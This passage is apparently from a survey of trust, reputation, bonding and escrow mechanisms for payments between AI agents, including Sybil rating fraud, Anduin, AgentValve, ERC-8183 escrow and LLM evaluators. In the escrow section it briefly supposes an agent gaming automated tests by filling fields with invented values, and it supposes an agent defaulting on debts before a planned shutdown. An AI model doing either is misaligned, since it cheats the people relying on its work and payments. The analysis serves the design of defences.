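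The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there, and gave a score of 70 in most of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

The flagged reviewers may not all be trying to deceive anyone. Where an agent has ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, we can measure how the flagged ratings change its average. On Ethereum they raise it by a median of 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents with a declared service, which buyers are most likely to choose. This looks like paid or self-written praise. But on BNB Smart Chain the flagged ratings lower the average by about 9 points, and on Base they hardly change it. Some flagged ratings could come from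 automated services that score thousands of agents through several accounts.

The percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates of how many reviewers aren't independent, rather than how many are dishonest. The number of reviews is still misleading, since A might take 20 linked accounts for 20 separate opinions. The finding that ratings are cheap to fake doesn't depend on the method for detecting Sybils.

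Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require proof of a real payment, limit the influence of each group of connected accounts, and make a rating more expensive as its influence grows. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because B can pay itself.

### Anduin: following the money

Anduin is a rating system that uses payments while allowing for this problem. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues developed it at Circle Research, part of the company behind the stablecoin USDC, and describe it in *Anduin* (2026). They collected data on 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. The payments totalled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

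To rate sellers for a buyer, Anduin works as follows:

1. It lists the sellers that the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds other buyers who have paid those sellers.
3. It looks at which further sellers these other buyers have paid. These are the candidates.
4. It calculates how much could flow from the first buyer to each candidate along these routes, using past payments as the limits on the links.

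B can create fake buyers and have them pay its own seller account, which costs only fees. But these buyers appear in step 2 only if they also pay a seller that the first buyer already uses. B doesn't control that seller, so it doesn't get the money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends $50 in this way can't get a rating above 50, no matter how many accounts it opens.

Plain maximum flow often produces ties. Suppose the first buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. A second buyer has paid both this seller and a candidate $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. The candidate's rating is 4, because all the flow has to pass through the first buyer's $4 link. Any other candidate with enough customers gets the same rating. The version of Anduin that performs best multiplies the $4 link by the number of buyers who connect it to the candidate. There are two here, so the link's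 limit becomes $8 and the rating rises to 8.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established seller for the first time. They checked how often each method, using only earlier payments, ranked that seller first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to get its own seller ranked first for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Correct first choice | Cost of taking first place |
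|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The $8,259 is 20% of what these buyers had spent in the previous 90 days, and 23 times the cost of fooling the similar method that only counts buyers. Ranking by overall usage looks even safer only because the most popular seller is so far ahead. An attacker could get into the top 25 by usage for $310, compared with $554 under Anduin.

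An attacker may need to fool only one large buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and becoming its top recommendation costs $291. A fraudulent seller that delivered nothing would recover this by capturing 2.3% of a similar amount of spending. The real cost may be even lower, because the fake buyers' payments to honest sellers buy services that the attacker might have needed anyway.

The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers that the buyer has already paid. That condition is hard to meet in a market where agents try out sellers for a cent. Suppose A once paid B $1 for genuine work, and B now wants to promote a second seller account. B opens 1,000 fake buyer accounts, each of which pays $1 to each of B's two seller accounts. B loses only the fees, which come to $34 for the 2,000 payments at the study's average of $0.017. By the formula for Anduin's best version,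 the second account gets a rating of 1,000, because the system multiplies A's $1 link by 1,000. Plain maximum flow would give it a 1. The change that makes the ratings more useful therefore also removes the protection once the buyer has paid a dishonest seller for one genuine job.

Anduin predicts whom a buyer will pay, not who delivers good work. A buyer who returns to a seller was probably satisfied, but about half of the buyer-seller pairs in the data have only one payment, and a payment to a fraudulent seller counts as much as any other. Anduin also rates only sellers. It can't show whether B would repay a debt to A, because B made all its x402 payments in advance.

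Anduin doesn't help newcomers at first. A buyer with no past payments sees no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a vetted list of sellers. A buyer sees no rating for a new seller, however good its work, until another buyer connected to that buyer has tried the seller. In exchange, neither side has to pay a deposit or register with anyone.

### AgentValve: limiting the loss instead of rating the seller

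*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system that limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with dishonest sellers at any moment, and makes all of a cheat's accounts share the same limit. The system doesn't try to assess how good each seller is.

AgentValve keeps a network of trust links like the one between A, C, D, H and B. If A wants to pay B $10 in advance, the payment goes through these steps:

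1. A's software searches for a route with enough unused trust. It finds one from A through D to B.
2. A smart contract checks the route, sends B the $10 and reserves $10 of trust on both links. Until A reports the result, none of B's fake accounts can use the same trust to attract another payment.
3. If B delivers, A reports success. The contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from A to B worth $10.
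4. If B doesn't deliver, A reports failure. The contract permanently removes $10 from both links. D's trust in B falls to zero, which cuts off B and all its fake accounts, and A's trust in D falls to $10.
5. If A reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the trust but adds no new link.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Under two simple rules based on the number or value of good reviews, 10,000 accounts could attract 10,000 times as much money as one. With AgentValve, the total stayed at the original limit. This result follows from the mathematics of cuts, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

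The system protects buyers who pay first. A supplier that works first could use the same kind of accounting to limit how much a group of connected buyers can owe it. That would solve the problem of 1,000 fake accounts each borrowing $10.

The limit applies to the money at risk at one time, so A can lose more than the limit over several deals. If B does ten honest $10 jobs, its direct link from A grows to $100, and B can then cheat on a larger job. If A doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and B can cheat again.

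Dishonest buyers can also do damage by paying for good work to earn trust, then falsely reporting failures to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the length of routes. If routes have at most six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them. As with Anduin, the attacker may have received useful work for that dollar.

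These protections make many honest deals impossible while the network is small. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of at most about $12 each between randomly chosen accounts. For 44 of them, the network didn't contain enough trust, whatever route the payment took. Even with generous limits on routes, only 50 went through. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks, but a new market won't start out dense. Even the simplest payment also costs $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, which is too much for a one-cent request.

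AgentValve starts with a set of accounts, called TrustRoots, that are assumed to be honest. A new seller can get a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit, such as $100 for a $100 limit. A cheat who pays this fee and then steals $100 gains nothing, and opening more accounts doesn't help because each needs its own fee.

But an honest newcomer pays the same fee. If it earns $10 on each $100 job, as A does from cleaning data, it needs ten jobs to recover the fee. It can instead start with a $10 limit and build up trust through small jobs, if it has small jobs to offer. Once the TrustRoots have granted all the trust their budgets allow, a newcomer has to wait even if it can afford the fee.

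## Pledging money that is lost on default

Newcomers to AgentValve pay a fee that they never get back, even if they are honest. A bond is a refundable alternative. B locks up money or another asset before A starts work, gets it back after paying A, and loses it if B defaults. On blockchains, a bond is usually called a "stake" and its seizure "slashing".

Rulers once gave each other hostages to make their promises credible. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to modern trade in a 1983 article, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) develops it for a supplier who has to spend money on an order before knowing whether the buyer will complete the purchase.

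Suppose A must spend $5 preparing a job that only B wants, and another $40 if B goes ahead. The result is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to B. B learns the value only after A has prepared, and can then cancel.

- **Without a bond**, A must charge $50 to break even, because B will cancel half the time. B cancels whenever the result is worth less than $50, even though finishing the job would cost A only $40.
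- **With a $5 bond** that goes to A if B cancels, A breaks even at a price of $45. B now goes ahead whenever the result is worth more than $40, because cancelling would cost it $5. Its average gain rises from $12.50 to $13.

B therefore has its own reason to offer the bond, since it gets a lower price in return.

### How large the bond must be

Let g be B's gain from defaulting, S the size of the bond, and p the probability that a default leads to its seizure. By defaulting, B gains g but loses pS on average, so it does best to pay if

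S ≥ g/p.

In the running example, B gains $100 by keeping the payment. If p is 0.9, the bond must be at least $111.

This formula assumes that B keeps the $100 even if it loses the bond. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for deterring false claims in supply chains, also considers the case where a cheat who is caught loses both the bond and the gain. The bond then needs to be only (1 − p)g/p, or about $11 here. But B can spend the $100 before anyone acts, so A should rely on the higher figure.

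If B could earn 8% a year on the money elsewhere, locking up $111 for 30 days costs it about $0.73. If there is also a 1% chance that B pays and loses the bond anyway, that costs another $1.11 on average. Together, these costs reduce B's $10 profit by $1.84. Gatta and colleagues warn that costs of this kind could make very large stakes self-defeating.

Wrongful seizure also weakens the deterrent, because B risks its bond whether it pays or not. If a is the probability of losing the bond after paying, the condition becomes S ≥ g/(p − a), which raises B's bond to about $112. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) applies this formula to people who report measurements. In its soil carbon example, a statistical test rejects 5% of honest reports, 7.7% of reports with a small manipulation and 29.4% of those with a large one. Because small manipulations are harder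 to detect, deterring them requires a bond of 36.8 times the gain, compared with 4.1 times for large ones. If all the sensors are of the same type, the test rejects dishonest reports no more often than honest ones, so no bond can deter cheating.

B would lose money by posting a bond under a test like this. At 4.1 times the gain, its bond would be $410, and a 5% chance of losing it would cost $20.50 per deal, twice B's profit. Even if locking up money were free, B would make a profit only if seizure were more than 11 times as likely after a default as after an honest payment. A larger bond doesn't help, because honest agents then lose more each time a bond is seized by mistake.

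### When the holder would rather keep the bond

If A holds the $111 itself, it can accept B's payment, deny receiving it and keep both. A can also cause the default, for example by going offline on day 30 so that B can't pay. Williamson calls this contrived cancellation and notes that a party can provoke a breach while keeping to the letter of the contract.

Williamson's remedy is to pledge something that the holder values less than the giver does. For example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should choose the one her captors will find less attractive, so that they aren't tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017), in an entry on this "ugly princess", uses this difference in value to distinguish a hostage from collateral, which both sides generally value equally. A program can make money a hostage in this sense by destroying the bond after a default instead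 of giving it to A.

However, destroying the bond leaves A without compensation. In the example where B could cancel, A would have to raise its price from $45 to about $48.90. B's average gain would fall to about $10.70, which is less than it would earn without any bond. Destroying the bond therefore makes more sense if honest agents rarely break their promises, or if A only wants to discourage bad customers from applying. Williamson also suggests a compromise in which the supplier recovers part of its loss.

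The holder also has to know how much the hostage matters to the giver. The economist David Friedman recalls in *The Hostage Problem* that King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son William hostage. John broke his word anyway, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. Friedman argues that Stephen had overestimated William's value to John. Pledging money avoids this problem, and if a program holds the money, nobody needs the resolve to carry out the threat.

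### One bond behind many promises

If B pledges the same $111 to ten suppliers and owes each of them $100, it can default on all ten and gain a net $889. B can also recover the bond by making a promise to a second account that it secretly controls, breaking that promise, and collecting the bond before A can claim it.

Some blockchain systems deliberately allow this kind of reuse, which they call restaking. Validators, who run the computers that check transactions on a blockchain, pledge a stake that they lose if they cheat. With restaking, the same stake also backs their promises to other services. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, show how a set of services can become unsafe even when each one appears to have plenty of protection:

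1. Three services each offer $1 to anyone who corrupts them. Three validators have $1 of stake each, and every validator supports two services.
2. Each service therefore has $2 of stake behind it, twice what an attacker could gain from that service alone. If all three validators attacked all three services, they would gain $3 and lose $3.
3. A software fault then wipes out one validator's stake. The other two can now corrupt all three services, gaining $3 and losing only $2.

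A margin of safety limits the damage. If every possible attack costs at least 10% more than it earns, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all stake can't lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%. With a 50% margin, the limit is 0.3%. But such a margin can be expensive. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) gives an example in which a service worth $1 to an attacker needs roughly 1,000 times as much stake as it would need on its own, because another service in the network is worth $1,000. It recommends limiting how much stake the services share.

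A program can stop an agent from pledging the same bond for several debts by reserving each bond for one named creditor, A, until the debtor, B, pays or A's time to complain runs out. B then needs ten bonds for ten debts, totaling $1,111.

### Bonds that lose value, and gains that nobody can measure

If B pledges $150 worth of a cryptocurrency instead of dollars and its price falls by more than 26%, the bond will be worth less than the necessary $111. B may then do better to default and let A have the bond.

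Lending programs on blockchains require collateral worth more than the loan and sell it if its price falls too far. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), an agent that borrows has to track the collateral's price and the interest it owes, and add collateral or repay part of the loan in time. If it is too slow, other traders race to close its position because the program pays them to do so.

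These sales can push the price down further. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026) simulates a market with 15 borrowers run by three small language models. The program sells seized collateral into a pool of 1,000 tokens and $100,000. Under the pool's pricing rule, selling 100 tokens would cut the price from $100 to about $83, which would put other borrowers' collateral at risk of seizure. This risk is greater when many agents run copies of the same model, because they may pledge the same asset and borrow up to the same limit. Pledging a dollar stablecoin avoids most of the price risk.

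It can also be hard to estimate g. B can gain only $100 by not paying, but if A receives confidential customer records to clean, it could perhaps sell them for $500 or $50,000. *ECO/CPO-DAG* gives an example stake of about 1.5 times the transaction's value, and warns that the stake must be larger if a lie can earn more than the transaction is worth. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the profit from an attack as given and describe estimating it as an open research problem. If nobody can estimate g, it may be easier to reduce it. For example, B could remove the names from the records before sending them.

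### A fully bonded borrower has received little credit

B needs $111 to owe A $100 for 30 days. If it has $111 in cash, it could simply pay A at the start.

The bond still lets B check the work before paying, and B may be able to pledge an asset it doesn't want to sell. But it doesn't help an agent that has no money until it sells the finished product. According to DefiLlama's *The Return of Uncollateralised Lending in Crypto*, demanding more collateral than the loan is worth replaces legal enforcement but restricts borrowing to people who already have capital. Xu points out that agents start with no assets, so they couldn't get credit under such a rule.

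B can post a smaller bond if it also has future business to lose. If B is sure to lose future business worth V when it defaults, the condition becomes

S ≥ (g − V)/p.

| Future business B would lose | Bond needed for a $100 debt |
|---|---|
| $0 | $111 |
| $19 | $90 |
| $40 | $67 |
| $100 or more | $0 |

The $40 is the value of B's monthly deals with A at δ = 0.8. The $19 is the value to B of access to credit at δ = 0.95, if B could instead pay in advance and lose only $1 a month.

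In *Agency Protocol*, Joseph (2025) proposes a system in which an agent backs each promise with a deposit. An agent with a record of keeping its promises makes smaller deposits later. The record applies to only one field of work, and the agent can't transfer it.

But if a defaulter can return under a new name by posting a full bond, the discount may deter default less than the money it replaces. With the costs above, each dollar off B's bond saves it about 1.7 cents per deal. At δ = 0.95, B would lose future savings worth about 31 cents today by defaulting. But taking a dollar off the bond also reduces B's expected loss from seizure by 90 cents, so the discount makes default more attractive overall unless δ is above about 0.98 or new accounts face other costs, such as a period without credit. B can also put the $100 it kept towards its next bond.

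Several agents can also share a bond. *ECO/CPO-DAG* suggests this for small suppliers, and *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agent economies, also includes a shared pool. Suppose ten agents put in $11.10 each. If B defaults on a $100 debt and the program seizes the whole pool, B loses only $11.10 of its own money and the other nine agents lose about $100. The pool can compensate A, but it doesn't deter B unless the other members choose their partners carefully or can make B repay them.

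### Pledging reputation, computing time or a certificate

Xu proposes that agents without money pledge their reputation, so that a default damages their score. Since a default should damage their score anyway, the pledge adds something only if they lose more of it than they otherwise would. An agent will also never value its score at more than what it would take to build another.

Computing time is closer to money. B could pledge hours bought from a cloud provider, and the provider could cancel them or transfer them to A if B defaults. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, suggests bonds of this kind but leaves their design to later work. Someone still has to pay for the hours first, so B needs capital or a backer. If the hours expire, B can't keep reusing the same bond.

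Baxi's main proposal is a certificate that limits how much an agent can promise. Auditors test whether the agent follows its constraints, resists false information and responds properly when someone challenges its decisions. The agent's worst result determines its level, and each level caps the total penalties the agent could owe under all its current contracts. The certificate contains a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so it becomes invalid if the operator installs a different model. It also loses force over time, and random audits can lower the agent's level sooner.

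A would have little reason to seize such a certificate unfairly, because A couldn't use it. But if B loses the certificate, a copy of B's model should pass the same tests under a new account. B's principal would then lose little more than the audit fee and some time, and only that loss can deter a default.

### Lending to agents without full collateral

A few companies have begun to lend to agents on easier terms. Clawloan's *Agent Documentation* describes unsecured loans of up to seven days at 2% to 8% a year. New agents can borrow $10 to $50, and agents that have repaid at least five loans can borrow $100 to $500. A $50 loan for a week at 8% earns 7.7 cents in interest, so one default cancels out the interest on about 650 loans. Lenders also get 5% of the borrower's profit, but the borrower reports that profit itself. If each loan earned its borrower $10, one default would cancel out the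 lender's income from about 87 loans.

These limits offer little protection against a patient cheat. An agent could take out five one-week loans of $50 each, pay a total of 38 cents in interest, and then qualify to borrow up to $500 and disappear.

In February 2026, Clawloan had $71 in its lending pool and had never made a loan, according to George (2026) in *Why Agents Shouldn't Borrow Money*, a post on a blog that presents its writer as an AI agent. George tried to borrow and got a server error. This is one informal report from early in the service's life, and Clawloan may have grown since.

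George argues that agents should borrow the computing power or data they need for a task, rather than cash. This reduces the gain from default, because $50 is easier to steal than a completed database query.

ClawCredit, a service from the company t54, works in roughly this way. It pays x402 sellers directly and at once and lets the agent repay later, so t54 takes the risk of default. To set a credit limit, it examines the agent's code and how the agent uses the service. It also collects prompts and records of the agent's reasoning, which some operators may not want to share. In the service's current phase, a human still has to make the repayments through a web page.

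Two lending schemes for AI agents give the lender more to rely on than the agent's promise. In April 2026, the start-up Bank of Bots announced what it called the first loan to an AI agent. According to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026), the agent applied, signed and received the money by itself. The lender relied partly on the agent's past transactions and also checked the human operator's identity. With ustack's *Agent Credit*, an agent borrows against collateral that its owner has already deposited with the lending program Aave, and the owner can withdraw permission at any time.

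Neither Clawloan's documentation nor t54's gives a default rate, and FF News doesn't report the size of the Bank of Bots loan, its interest rate or whether the agent repaid it. The announcements show that some lenders are willing to try lending to agents, but not that agents repay. Investors seem cautious. bondcredit, a project that has placed $100,000 with agents, says that lenders have expressed interest in providing about $5 million, but that much of this depends on cover for losses.

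*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that includes cover from an underwriter. In its example, a user gives an agent $10 to exchange for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee stays locked until it finishes the job. The agent also pledges $1, and the user pays an underwriter $0.20 to cover the $10.

If the agent steals the $10, it loses the $1 bond and the $2 fee but still ends up $7 better off than if it had done the job honestly, so the bond is far too small to deter theft by itself. If the seized dollar goes towards the user's compensation, the underwriter loses $9, and the $0.20 premium covers its losses only if fewer than about 2.2% of jobs fail in this way. The underwriter therefore has to judge which agents are safe, and Hua and colleagues let each underwriter decide how.

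### Why a bond works for an anonymous agent

A can rely on a full bond without knowing B's name, history or principal. B can open a thousand accounts, but each must pledge its own $111 to owe A $100. If B defaults and abandons an account, it loses the bond. If ten copies of one model default together, A can claim ten separate bonds, though these may not cover the debts if the copies all pledged the same asset and its price has collapsed.

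The bond also still works if B changes. If B's operator erases its memory, the money stays locked and the principal still has a reason to pay. In the earlier example, an agent whose operator will shut it down at midnight does best to default on $72, but an $80 bond with reliable enforcement makes paying the better choice. If the operator gives B a new model that ignores its losses and defaults anyway, A is still compensated, as long as the program pays the bond to A instead of destroying it.

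All of this requires a reliable way to tell whether B broke its promise. This is easy if B has promised to pay on a blockchain, because a program can check whether $100 reached A's address by day 30. Then p is close to 1, and the bond needs to be only slightly larger than the debt. It is harder if B pays first and A pledges a bond on its promise to deliver clean data. A program can check that a file arrived, but often someone has to decide whether the data is clean, and A's bond is then only as reliable as that decision.

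## Escrow and the question of who judges delivery

If B puts its $100 into escrow before A starts work, A no longer has to know who B is or whether B keeps its promises. B can't take the money back after A delivers, and A can't collect it without delivering, as long as someone or something can reliably decide whether A delivered.

### A job under ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a draft Ethereum standard for escrowed jobs, dated February 2026. Its proposers cited more than $3 million of trade between agents on the Virtuals platform, with no escrow and no check on the work. Mao, Wang and colleagues repeat this figure in *SoK* (2026) but warn that nobody has audited it.

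Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, give each job a client, who pays, a provider, who does the work, and an evaluator, who decides whether the provider has delivered. If B hires A, the job passes through these states:

1. **Open.** B creates the job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. A and B agree on a price. B can still cancel.
2. **Funded.** B deposits $100 with the program and can no longer withdraw it. A does the work, although the evaluator can already reject the job at this stage.
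3. **Submitted.** A records a reference to the finished work, such as its hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the file. Only the evaluator can now accept or reject it.
4. **Completed, Rejected or Expired.** If the evaluator accepts, the program pays A. If the evaluator rejects, the program refunds B. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to B.

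Silence therefore favours the buyer. If A delivers and the evaluator crashes, A has spent $90 and gets nothing.

The standard also lets B name itself as evaluator. B can then read the clean data, reject it and get its $100 back, which leaves A with the same $90 loss as in the original deal. A should accept such a job only if it would also have delivered to B on credit.

The evaluator's pay can distort its decisions too. In the standard's reference code, the evaluator earns a percentage of the price only if it accepts the work. With a 2% fee on a $100 job, it gets $2 for accepting and nothing for rejecting. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum has tried a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs, which removes this bias if the evaluator earns the fee whether it accepts or rejects the work.

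Under the standard, a rejection is final and cannot be appealed. One participant in the same forum thread suggested letting a provider correct a small mistake and submit again. Another argued that payment should go through by default, because a healthy market has few disputes.

### When a program can check delivery

The evaluator can be a program. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested this on jobs whose answers a program can verify, using scripted failures such as an evaluator that doesn't respond. With an ordinary account as evaluator, the escrow paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. A program that checked the answers stopped all the wrong payments, but the escrow still paid for only 8 correct submissions because the provider couldn't start the check itself. When the provider could start it, the escrow paid for all 16. Because the failures were scripted,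 these results don't measure how often such failures would happen in practice.

A swap of one digital asset for another needs no evaluator. Suppose A and B want to exchange tokens on two different blockchains, so that no single program can hold both. They can use a hash lock, which relies on the fact that anyone can compute the hash of a secret number but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the number. *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts* (2018) describes the following sequence, here with example deadlines:

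1. A chooses a secret number and computes its hash.
2. A locks its tokens in a program on the first blockchain. The program will give them to B if B supplies the secret within 48 hours, and will otherwise return them to A.
3. B locks its own tokens on the second blockchain under the same hash, but gives A only 24 hours.
4. A supplies the secret to B's program and collects B's tokens. This makes the secret public.
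5. B copies the secret, supplies it to A's program and collects A's tokens.

If either side stops before step 4, both get their own tokens back. *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) explains that the two deadlines must differ because otherwise A could collect at the last second and leave B no time to do the same. B still loses its tokens if it goes offline after step 4 and misses its deadline. A also has up to a day to watch prices and back out if the swap has become a bad deal.

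Herlihy extends the method to longer loops. For example, Alice can pay Bob, Bob can pay Carol, and Carol can give Alice a car whose title is on a blockchain, with each deadline one step earlier than the one before.

A can sell an existing file similarly, by sending it encrypted and then selling the key, but B has to know that the key will open the right file. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) assumes that B already has the correct file's hash. Both sides post a deposit. If B complains, a program decrypts what A sent, compares the hashes, and takes the deposit of whichever side lied. Honest trade is then the only equilibrium, even with small deposits. However, a spiteful seller can send unreadable data, and the program then destroys the payment and both deposits.

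This doesn't work for A's cleaning job, because nobody knows the hash of the clean data until A has produced it. B could write tests instead, such as a check for empty fields. But A would then have a reason to pass the tests with as little work as possible, perhaps by filling the empty fields with invented values.

### When only the buyer and seller can judge

If no program can check the work and the two sides don't want a third party, they can both lock up deposits until B confirms delivery. In *Safe Remote Purchases*, a sample contract in the documentation for the Vyper programming language, each side locks up twice the price. For the $100 job, A and B each deposit $200, and half of B's deposit is the payment. When B confirms, A receives $300 and B receives $100. If B never confirms, the $400 stays locked forever, because the contract has no deadline.

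| | B confirms | B never confirms |
|---|---|---|
| A delivers | A gains $10, B gains $10 | A loses $290, B loses $90 |
| A delivers nothing | A gains $100, B loses $100 | A loses $200, B loses $200 |

If A delivers, B does best to confirm, because it gets its $100 deposit back. But B also does best to confirm if A delivers nothing, since it then loses $100 instead of $200. If both sides care only about money and never meet again, A delivers nothing, because it can foresee that B will confirm anyway.

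Honesty is an equilibrium only if A expects B to refuse often enough. If B refuses with probability *r* after receiving nothing, A gains an average of 100(1 − *r*) − 200*r* dollars by cheating, compared with $10 by delivering. A therefore does better by delivering if *r* is above 0.3. Without A's deposit, *r* would have to be above 0.9. Even with the deposit, B must sometimes be willing to lose $100 to punish A for cheating.

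Either side can also extort the other by holding up its money. After A delivers, B can demand another $50 before it confirms. If B refused to confirm, A would lose the $300 it is waiting for, while B would lose only its $100 deposit. A can also deliver nothing and offer to return part of the payment if B confirms.

In *Escrow*, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi, considered a version of escrow without extra deposits, in which the buyer can release the payment but can't take it back. The buyer then loses nothing by refusing to pay a cheat, but gains nothing by paying an honest seller. Satoshi expected that a cheat might offer to return half the money if the buyer released it, and that almost everyone would refuse on principle when the sum was modest. The buyer would also have little reason to believe the offer. AI agents may be easier to exploit, because a program can make the refund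 automatic, and an agent that tries only to save its principal's money would accept it.

B could make its refusal believable by using a program to commit to it in advance, but sellers can use such programs too. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyses two published escrow designs. In one of them, a seller can use such a commitment to make a buyer reject goods it has received and lose its deposit.

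A deadline would stop the money from staying locked forever. But whichever side receives the money by default would then gain from delay.

### When quality needs judgment

A and B can agree on an arbiter and call on it only if they disagree. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes a contract that makes false complaints and false denials unprofitable by requiring both sides to bet on the ruling. Suppose B's $100 payment is already in escrow. If B complains, it adds a bet of, say, $100 that the arbiter will rule in its favour. A can concede, and B gets its payment and bet back, or A can match the bet, and the arbiter rules. The winner gets its own bet back plus the $100 payment, and the loser's bet pays the arbiter.

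Suppose the arbiter is wrong 20% of the time. If A delivered, it gains an average of $60 by contesting a false complaint, because it has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. If A didn't deliver, contesting costs it $60 on average, so it concedes. B can foresee this and complains only when A failed to deliver, so the arbiter never has to rule. Any bet between $25 and $400 would work. With a 40% error rate, the bet has to be between about $67 and $150, and with an error rate of 50% or more, no bet works.

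*Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) derives a formula for deposits in a similar dispute. The formula requires the buyer of a $100 item to deposit $225 if the judge errs 10% of the time, and $600 if it errs 40%.

A named arbiter may be dishonest as well as mistaken. Schwartzbach describes darknet markets whose operators held customers' payments in escrow and then disappeared with the money. If a program holds the money, it can limit the arbiter to deciding whether A or B receives it, but either of them could still offer the arbiter a bribe.

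#### Jurors who pledge money

A panel of jurors is harder to bribe than one arbiter, especially if nobody knows in advance who will serve. Kleros, a court that runs on a blockchain, draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to the money they have pledged, so a juror can't get more seats by splitting a stake among many accounts, as Sun and colleagues point out. A participant in the *ERC-8183* thread proposes a similar random draw of evaluators, so that a client can't choose its own judge.

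In many such systems, jurors lose money if they vote against the majority. This discourages careless voting, but it rewards jurors for predicting one another's votes. A juror who finds a subtle fault in A's data may do best to ignore it if the others are likely to miss it.

An attacker can exploit this rule at little cost. Suppose jurors earn $1 if they vote with the majority and lose $10 if they don't. A has delivered bad data, and promises $12 to any juror who votes to accept it and is outvoted. If the majority accepts, a juror gets $1 for accepting and loses $10 for rejecting. If the majority rejects, a juror gets $2 for accepting (the $12 bribe minus the $10 penalty) and $1 for rejecting. So accepting is best whatever the others do. If all the jurors accept, none of them is outvoted, and A wins without paying any bribes.

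#### Claims that stand unless someone objects

It's usually cheaper to assume that A delivered unless somebody challenges this within, say, a day, because then nobody has to pay a judge for the many jobs that go well.

The weakness is that people stop checking if they rarely find anything wrong. Suppose a check costs $2 and a successful challenger earns $20. An outsider will check only if the chance of bad work is above 10%, so a seller can escape notice by cheating slightly less often. B will check if the chance is above 2%, because it has $100 to recover, but it has to be online in time and able to recognise bad work. If A disputes the challenge, an arbiter, a jury or a program still has to decide who is right.

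### When the evaluator is an AI agent

For most small jobs, an AI agent is the only judge cheap enough to assess quality. Sun and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge 120 answers that humans had already rated for helpfulness. Humans had given 48 of the answers a good rating and 72 a lower one. The table shows results for four versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese models:

| Evaluator | Weaker answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
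|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The models that approved fewer weak answers also rejected more good ones. Three of these four models are small, so today's strongest models may do better. Human ratings of helpfulness are also a less precise standard than a contract with clear criteria.

Another model, GLM-5.3, gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it used up its word limit while reasoning. Under ERC-8183, the provider goes unpaid when this happens. Sun and colleagues also passed all the verdicts through the escrow, which carried out every one as given, even when the verdict was wrong.

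#### Shared blind spots

Adding more evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the weaker answers. When Sun and colleagues also required approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, the number fell to 17, but only because Gemma failed to return a usable vote on the other two.

If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ, then *n* evaluators are worth only

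*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine evaluators count as 1.8, and even a thousand count as slightly less than two. Copies of one model with the same instructions would be still more alike.

Using models from different companies should help, but agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. ThoughtProof, which builds a tool for this purpose, reported in the *ERC-8183* thread that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 difficult ones. Its test was small, and it wrote the difficult cases itself.

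#### Bribes

An evaluator without a bond risks only its future business if it sells a verdict. That risk may be enough to deter an evaluator with a steady income from fees, like the law merchant's judge, but one that has just opened an account has almost nothing to lose.

Suppose a cheat needs *t* evaluators to approve bad work, and would gain *g* if they did. Let *q* be the chance that an evaluator loses its bond for a false approval. Sun and colleagues show that bribery doesn't pay if each bond is larger than

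*g*/(*tq*).

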